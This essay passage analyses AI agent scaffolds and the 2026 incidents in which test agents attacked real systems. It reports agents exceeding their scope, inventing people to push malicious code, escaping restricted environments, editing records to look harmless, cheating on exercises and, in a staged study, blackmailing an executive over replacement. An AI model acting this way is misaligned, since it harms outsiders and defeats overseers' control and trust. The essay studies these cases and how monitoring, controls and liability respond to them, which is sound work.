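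But the agents mostly failed. In tests by Megan Kinniment and colleagues that year, four agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none could do harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. A year later, Aschenbrenner wrote that a model working on its own for long still "goes off the rails or gets stuck".

Simple loops work much better with later models. The 60-line coding agent of Lieret and colleagues is, if anything, simpler than Auto-GPT. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using one fixed scaffold per benchmark. For GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, the scaffold was a loop in the style of ReAct, a prompting method from 2022. Newer models were substantially more accurate,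 although the loop's design was older than all of them.

Long tasks magnify small differences between models. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% per step it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. Real agents can recover from some errors, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a better model could make a useless loop useful without any change to the loop's code.

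A scaffold can unlock only behavior that the model can sustain. Competition produced Auto-GPT within weeks, but developers then spent years improving models before similar loops worked well. This is good evidence that competition leads to agents, but weaker evidence that it unlocks agency already latent in the weights, because most of the later success came with different weights.

Aschenbrenner thought an AI system that could replace a remote worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, though perhaps not a much better one. His forecast of the product has held up well. In launch materials described in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best model for using a computer. OpenAI designed it to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications. But we can't infer from the success of a model several generations later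 how much of this work GPT-4 could have done in a better scaffold.

### How much buyers want agents

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

Firms' own reports support this up to a point. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Coding agents are a large part of this, with 31% of respondents at large organisations reporting that they were scaling them. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because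 it could build it with coding agents.

The same survey also shows the limits of demand. At smaller organisations, the share of respondents scaling agents stayed at 22%. Overall, 47% of respondents were scaling chatbots across the organisation, compared with about 20% for agents. Agents are also unevenly spread within firms. The survey figures that IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites for particular functions range from 12% in IT to 3% in manufacturing. About a fifth of respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI, so even a scaffold that is cheap to build can be expensive to run.

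Results have come more slowly than many firms hoped. The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. In the 2025 survey, the share who expected AI to reduce their workforce was about double the share who reported a reduction a year later. These figures reflect respondents' impressions, and most concern AI in general, not just agents.

Flat profits fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread slowly, but don't refute Aschenbrenner's forecast. He predicted that firms would find early agents laborious to integrate, and that much of the economic value would arrive in a jump once an agent could join a company like a new employee. Slow adoption will favor Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast over his only if it continues after agents that need little integration go on sale.

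### Why a buyer might prefer less agency

A supporter of the tool view can accept that agents save time and still doubt that buyers will always want them. Whether they should depends largely on what a mistake costs. Suppose an agent completes a task correctly with probability p, a person can check its work for a cost c and catches every error, and an uncaught error costs L. Letting the agent work unchecked is cheaper only if:

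(1 − p) × L < c

If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and a check costs $5, skipping the check saves money only when an error costs less than $50. If an error costs $10,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99.95% of the time before skipping the check saves money. Checking is worth less when the checker is imperfect, as the later human partners in advanced chess were, so the agent can then go unchecked at a lower success rate.

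Coding agents have spread fastest partly because programmers can test code before they use it, which makes many errors easy to catch. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that human review has let coding assistants become popular despite imperfect reliability. They add that a 90% success rate may suit an assistant but be unacceptable in a system that works alone.

A buyer needs to know more than an agent's average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured how consistently an agent succeeded or failed. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)². Two agents that are both right 80% of the time can therefore have different scores. An agent that always solves the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth scores 1, while an agent that solves every task four times out of five scores 0.36. A buyer can give the first agent the tasks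 it handles and keep the rest for people, but has to check everything the second one does.

Overall reliability improved only a little across models released over 24 months. This measure combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It improved moderately on a customer-service benchmark but barely on GAIA. The best recent models broke rules much less often, but on GAIA they didn't get noticeably better at recognising which of their answers were wrong. A firm would need agents to do this so that it could check only the doubtful answers.

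Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the paper and chose its metrics, though they acknowledge that other choices are possible. The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, and each benchmark used a single scaffold. A scaffold with better checks might make the same models more reliable, and rival firms have a strong incentive to build one.

Many buyers may therefore prefer a constrained workflow, in which fixed code sets the order of the steps and the model does only the parts that need judgement. Gwern acknowledges that Drexler likewise argued that narrow tools would win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Legal liability also favours constrained workflows, because it makes an agent's errors more expensive for the firm that uses it. A British Columbia tribunal, for example, has confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell customers.

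This is consistent with Gwern's claim as he worded it, because he makes an exception for agents that are "considerably worse", and an unreliable agent is considerably worse for the job. But that exception covers a lot of the economy. Competition will lead companies to use agents in software development long before it leads them to put agents in charge of anything where a rare mistake is ruinous, and it may keep some agents under close supervision indefinitely.

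### The pauses of September 2026

Developers can also hold models back. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its restricted environments during the pause, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI also barred these models from accessing the internet during training.

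In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). OpenAI said the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorisation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version.

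These events show that a company can delay unlocking agency despite strong commercial pressure, at least while it alone holds the weights. They also count against the idea that a developer will release anything that works. But the delays were short, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the cancellation held back a better agent rather than the first one.

The length of the delays is also weak evidence of how long a rival would wait. OpenAI says it resumed training once it had made repairs, so the 11 days don't show how long it was prepared to fall behind. A harder test would be a problem that took a year to fix while competitors kept releasing models. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as in a heated battle for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Both companies had said it would make sense to pace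 development, but neither could rely on the other to wait.

A developer has much less control after release, since anyone with access to a model can try a new scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose rapidly after the benchmark appeared, which shows how quickly outside groups can do this. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them. To allow for later improvements, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means applying protections at capability levels below those currently thought dangerous.

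*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that restricting agents could backfire. If people will build them anyway, a delay gives non-agentic models time to become better planners, so the first influential agents will be more capable. The post suggests that it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning models. This argument assumes that the delay is temporary and that nobody uses it to make agents safer. OpenAI, however, used its pause to close escape routes, which makes later agents easier to contain.

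### What the forecast can't settle

Even if every premise about the market is true, the competition argument only shows that people will use a latent capacity for agency if models have one. It gives no independent reason to think they do, because the market rewards a working combination whichever part the ability comes from. Competition also led manufacturers to put engines into carriages, but this doesn't show that an engine by itself has a latent capacity to drive.

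Both views can therefore accept the forecast. Both predict more agents on sale next year, so counting agents can't settle which view is right.

The forecast is also hard to refute without a date, because its supporters can call any delay temporary. A better version would be that once a model can do a job reliably in some scaffold, and at lower cost than a person, firms will deploy it without supervision within, say, two years. This version would be weakened if firms in many industries kept paying for supervision or fixed workflows well past that point, with no law requiring them to. It would also be weakened if all the leading developers observed a pause of several years while knowing that their unreleased models could do valuable work. Slow adoption of unreliable agents would not count against it, since buyers would have a good reason to wait.

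Testing whether competition unlocks a capacity already in the weights requires an older model. Researchers could put GPT-4 in the best scaffolds of 2026, without letting a stronger model write its plans, and give it the tasks that current models complete in a simple loop. If it did well, competition was slow to unlock an ability the model already had in 2023. If it still got stuck after a few dozen steps, today's commercial agents owe much of their ability to later training, and Auto-GPT's builders had no such ability to unlock.

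## Unrequested behaviour under scaffolds: where the goals come from and who answers for it

Putting GPT-4 in a modern scaffold would test what its weights can do, but it would reveal much less about the system's agentic tendency, meaning what it would do when a task went badly and nobody was checking its work. The question of tendency became pressing in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test attacked real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

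Unrequested behaviour is easier to trace if we separate the goal, the means, and the inclinations behind the choice of means. If a user asks a coding agent to get the tests passing and it deletes the one that fails, the user supplied the goal and the model chose the means. One deletion doesn't establish an inclination. An inclination should show up repeatedly and, if training produced it, in more than one scaffold. The scaffold also affects the behaviour, because it determines what the system can access, what reply the model gets when it asks a question, and how long it can keep trying.

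### Goals from the prompt, means from the model

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyberattack skills. The evaluation group METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same motive in a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. According to The Indian Express, some of the assigned tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended.

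Nobody asked for the break-in, but it served a goal close to one that OpenAI had set. The goals differ in that a marking scheme is much more useful for getting a high mark than for solving the problem. Training that rewards high scores could incline a model towards seeking them, and a prompt that asks it only to solve the problem wouldn't remove that inclination.

A smaller incident in the same month is easier to analyse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents through a cyberattack exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.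 The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI says the agent did all this to complete the exercise, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits a system that, like a genie, fulfils a request by means the person making it would have ruled out.

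The people who wrote the prompt and built the test also contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the seven models, says the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But AISI concedes that it never told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't finish the exercise without exceeding its intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in other runs the agent acted the same way even when it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

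The programmer Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had provided open internet access and disabled the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. Those choices explain why the attacks were possible, but not why the agents attacked outsiders in 10 of the 122 runs and not the rest, under broadly the same permissions.

### Editing the evidence in front of a model

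Anthropic (2026) did more than read transcripts. In an alignment assessment published that autumn, it examined incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cyberattack exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack.

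In July, Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The change came partly from what Anthropic calls resampling. Investigators restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it could see, and recorded what it did next. Such an edit varies one piece of information while keeping the weights and most of the history fixed.

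| Model | What the investigators changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added clearer signs that the systems were real | It acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added unambiguous evidence that the systems were real | It stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead significantly less often |
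| Internal research model | Repeated parts of a run in which it had stopped by itself | It usually carried on attacking |

The last row shows the risk of judging a model by a single run. In the original transcript alone, the research model looks like the most responsible of the three because it stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but Anthropic now thinks this may have been luck.

In another experiment, investigators took the results that Mythos 5 had received from its commands and showed each one separately to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. The weights were identical, so the difference must have come from the context, which by then held the assigned task and many hours of work on it. Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly but tended not to under the pressure of an unfinished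 task. The error required both the weights and the message history.

Anthropic names two tendencies behind the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had previously reported milder cases of both.

To compare models, Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Since the situation was the same for all three models, this is good evidence that the weights affect how often the behaviour occurs. The percentages are less reliable, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that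 their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a target it believes is fake may not attack a real one.

A search of the training data found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that its training tasks directly reward it. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced it, but this does not explain how the tendency got into the weights.

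In these incidents, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 was less open in AISI's exercise, which the assessment doesn't cover. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly challenged its code. Both sets of incidents are consistent with a model pursuing the goal it was given.

Anthropic is judging its own products here, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. It nevertheless attributed part of the fault to the model, when it could have tried to protect its reputation by continuing to blame a supplier's configuration error.

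### The charge that the scene produces the behaviour

Staged tests had already drawn criticism. In the best-known one, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managed a fictional company's email, where they could read that the company planned to replace them and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Instructions against such behaviour made the blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

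*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI itself, compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been cueing Nim's signs without realising it.

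Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers don't want. They object that these studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, rest on vague theory and use unwarranted language about what models want or know. A prompt can also cue the behaviour being studied, as Nim's trainers cued his signs. In one study they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They then showed it that its developers wanted something different, and gave it a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disables the mechanism may be scheming, but it is also doing roughly what it was told.

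The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the blackmail scene. A story with a threat, a secret and a deadline suggests one particular ending, which appears many times in the human writing used to train these systems. Summerfield and colleagues say they want more rigorous methods because they take the risk seriously.

One reply is that real users write leading prompts too. Many people tell an agent to keep going until the job is done, and some will give it access to their email. If an ambitious instruction and a tempting file are enough to produce harmful conduct in a test, developers need to know, whether or not "scheming" is the right word. This reply defends the tests as safety checks, but not as evidence that a model brings its own goals to every scaffold.

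The events of 2026 also make it implausible that agents attack outsiders only when researchers script it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were trying to measure hacking skill, and none of them had designed an exercise to produce such attacks. The exercises were still far from neutral, since they told the agents to behave as attackers and some had no legitimate solution. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

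The most useful response has been to add the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Anthropic's edited transcripts, for example, allow each run to be compared with a nearly identical one. *SchemeArena* (2026) separates tendency from capability. It examines when agents scheme of their own accord, then measures how well they succeed when given guidance on how to do it. It also tests whether reasoning about a scheme leads to action, and whether the action can occur without such reasoning.

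*SchemeArena* also simulates its tools, because real ones change or fail between runs. A separate model, GPT-4o, generates each tool's output from its description, and the same simulator is used for all models and conditions. This makes comparisons fairer but the tests somewhat less realistic. The models tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also much less advanced than those involved in the incidents.

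### Different models under like conditions

Of the 19 unsanctioned actions catalogued in AISI's incident, 17 came from Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like strong evidence that an agent's tendencies don't come entirely from its prompt and scaffold, because if they did, replacing the model should make little difference.

But the models didn't have equal numbers of runs. Mythos 5 had 43 and Sol had 35, which left 44 for the other five models. Many of the actions also belong together, since AISI traces most of them to a single sustained effort by one agent. Counting runs is fairer than counting actions. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine:

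- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or 3%
- the other five models: none of 44 runs

If the two named models had the same tendency and every run were independent, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One unusual run could therefore have made others more likely.

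The comparison also assumes that the models faced the same conditions. The exercise used two different simulated networks, and some prompts were faulty. If Mythos 5 received more of the faulty prompts, the people who wrote them are responsible for part of its higher rate. The models may have had different scaffolds too, even though they were in the same exercise. AISI's count makes it likely that the weights mattered, but it isn't enough to measure their effect precisely.

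AISI later ran a test in which nothing could reach a live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

How strongly these percentages suggest a real difference between the models depends on the number of runs. If each model had the same number, the smallest number that gives both 29.2% and 6.3% is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. With unequal numbers, the percentages could come from 7 attacks in 24 runs by Astra and 1 in 16 by Sol, which chance could plausibly produce.

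A model too weak to complete an attack scores zero however willing it is, so GPT-5.5's zero could reflect less ability, more restraint or both. The rate of attempts would measure tendency better, especially under clear instructions. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so an ambiguous prompt can't be the whole explanation.

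In this test, Astra was the only one of the three models that asked for permission before attacking, and it did so often. The scaffold's automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the message. Asking was a good habit that came from the model. A scaffold that passed the question to a person, or answered no, might have prevented some of the attacks.

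Astra doesn't do worse than Sol in every test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, though Astra was more likely to be flagged for searching for credentials. OpenAI says its tests show that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In Astra's system card, as revised in September 2026, OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

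Both results could be right, since Astra may respect limits more often than Sol in everyday work and less often in a hard cyberattack exercise. If so, the size and even the direction of the difference between them would depend on the setting, like the interaction between model and scaffold in the capability experiments. There may then be no general answer to which model is safer.

Another set of AISI tests supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder, five models sometimes cheated on cyber tasks that had clear rules and a legitimate solution, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, nearly as often as Sol at 12.6%, but it completed none of the attacks in the later simulation. A model's willingness to take shortcuts inside an exercise therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will attack outsiders.

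The clearest differences between models may be in how they describe what they do. In a staged study from April 2026, AISI tested whether Claude models would continue sabotage already under way in the history they were given. When that history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's private reasoning conflicted with what it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know the cause and warns that the models may have recognised the test. Still, it would be hard to attribute such a gap to a history the models shared.

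### Rival readings of the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in attracted the most attention, and commentators drew very different conclusions from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the break-in as both an alignment failure and a security failure, but primarily a security failure. They agree with AI safety researchers that such incidents urgently call for new technical and policy measures. They expect extra spending on control, meaning limits outside the model, to do more good than extra spending on alignment. They argue that known controls would have prevented the break-in, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. But they don't think existing methods will be enough for more capable agents, so they think control needs research too.

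They also admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly skills could improve in a single field such as hacking. Their overconfidence about precautions matters most to the tool view, on which a designer can withhold agency from a system or confine it. Nothing in the incident refutes this, but such limits protect people only if companies impose them.

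Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that this case gives some support to their wider outlook. The agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done, as one would expect if dangers grow gradually. That reading is reasonable, but a single early warning can't show that later failures will also be visible in time.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, attribute the agents' behaviour to company decisions. By their account, OpenAI staff first noticed forbidden internet access on 26 May. After another warning in late June, staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The company resumed the work on 7 July, days after discovering a serious compromise of its own systems, and didn't shut down the research models until 23 July. Nguyen and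 colleagues see no evidence that these agents were beyond control.

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but allows the model a larger role. He and Samir Passi use the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose how to pursue its task. OpenAI gave its agents a good deal of this freedom, and they used it to get further than the company had authorised. In his account, different teams each saw part of the problem, and those who led the later security response didn't know what earlier responders had found. OpenAI has since reported that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

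Another argument concerned the language used to describe the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read account in which three successive "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses a rebuttal by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Seth objects to describing the agents as feeling excitement, wanting things and dying. He fears that such language distracts from lax containment, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted, and encourages calls for AI rights.

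Seth is right that nothing in the incident shows that the agents felt anything. But his claim that agents do what their code tells them, as water runs downhill, describes language-model agents poorly, because no programmer wrote the commands that these agents ran. Agency in the sense used here doesn't require feelings, so investigators of the break-in can ask what the agents were trying to achieve, as METR did, without assuming that they minded failing.

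The writer Eryk Salvaggio, whose argument The Indian Express summarises, makes the narrower and more defensible point that words like "deceptive" and "rogue" can imply intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish. "Rogue" is particularly unhelpful because it suggests an agent that has abandoned its assigned goal, whereas almost everything published about these incidents describes agents that pursued the goal too single-mindedly.

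### Why responsibility doesn't follow agency

Nguyen and colleagues hold companies accountable and deny that model outputs reflect any independent agency. The first position doesn't depend on the second. A hospital can be liable for the mistake of a surgeon who makes her own decisions, and a factory owner can be liable for a boiler explosion. Deciding whether an AI system is more like the surgeon or the boiler therefore doesn't settle who should be liable.

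Responsibility for harm usually depends on who could have foreseen it, who could have prevented it and who stood to gain from the activity. Each of these is a person or an organisation, whether the agency belongs to the model or to the surrounding system. Singh likewise holds that builders and deployers remain responsible for an agent's limits even when they couldn't have anticipated its particular course of action. Narayanan and Kapoor want lawmakers to make companies' liability for their agents explicit, including for agents still in development.

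Separating the question of agency from the question of responsibility also blocks one way for companies to avoid blame. The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar told The Indian Express that companies describe a system as autonomous and surprising, and themselves as its worried guardians, when the harm is spectacular, but switch to calling it a tool that a customer misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". Companies can use both descriptions as excuses only if people assume that responsibility follows agency.

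Where the agency lies still matters to investigators in a more limited way. Running a model without a barrier is more careless if the company knows that the model tends to disregard signs that a target is real, so evidence about the model's behaviour can strengthen the case against the company. Nguyen and colleagues worry that an inquiry that starts from the model's behaviour will supply the company's defence. That could happen if investigators looked only at the model, but they do need to examine it to establish what the company had reason to expect.

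Responsibility is harder to divide between companies. OpenAI both trained the models involved in the July break-in and ran the test, so no division is needed there. In Anthropic's incidents, Anthropic trained and ran the models, while an outside partner built the exercises. In AISI's case, Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI chose to open the internet connection, disable the filters and leave certain instructions out. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened. Anthropic still has to correct the model's tendency, because the next customer may make some of the same choices.

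What a firm can foresee also changes over time. AISI says that before these incidents it wasn't clear that models trained for good conduct needed to be told not to manipulate real people. AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have now all published accounts of such behaviour, so a firm that gives a comparable model open internet access, a difficult goal and no monitoring can hardly claim that similar behaviour was unforeseeable.

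### What the rules test

Regulators must decide whether to examine the model, the whole system, or both. The European Union's AI Act covers both, placing some duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and others on those who provide or deploy AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the duties for models. For the most powerful models, it asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations, which can include scaffolding, tools, extra computing and further training, so that tests don't understate what a model can do. The elicitation should at least match what people misusing the model could realistically manage, and how the provider expects others to use it, including the scaffolds and tools they will connect. Providers therefore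 have to run the model as part of a system to meet a duty that applies to the model itself.

Strong elicitation suits tests of capability better than tests of tendency, since it can create the behaviour that the evaluator then records. A better test of tendency would use several ordinary scaffolds and vary the instructions, so that some versions forbid the harmful means and others don't mention them. It would also include tasks with no permitted solution. Anthropic says it had never tested a cyber exercise with no permitted solution before its incidents, and it has since added one.

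In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University, Liu argues that people should evaluate a deployed agent's model and harness together, because a test of the model alone can't cover badly scoped permissions, stolen credentials or a corrupted memory file. He recommends that regulators require assurance of the harness, in proportion to the risk, in public procurement and product conformity checks. He also wants them to treat plug-ins and tool connections as part of the software supply chain.

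His case is strong for permissions but less practical as a complete testing system. Ten models and twenty scaffolds make 200 pairs to test, and each new version of a scaffold adds ten more. A regulator could instead require the developer to test each model's tendencies across a varied sample of scaffolds, and require the deployer to show that its own permissions, monitoring and shutdown work whatever the model outputs. The AISI and Anthropic incidents each involved both kinds of failure, in the model's tendencies and in the controls around it.

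Neither sort of test examines managers' decisions, which Nguyen and colleagues and Singh think investigators should examine. METR's investigation of the July break-in didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its planned remedies. METR also acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite it back had influenced some judgements during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its main conclusions. Public authorities don't need an invitation, and by November 2026 a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. They can ask who saw the warnings and why the tests continued.
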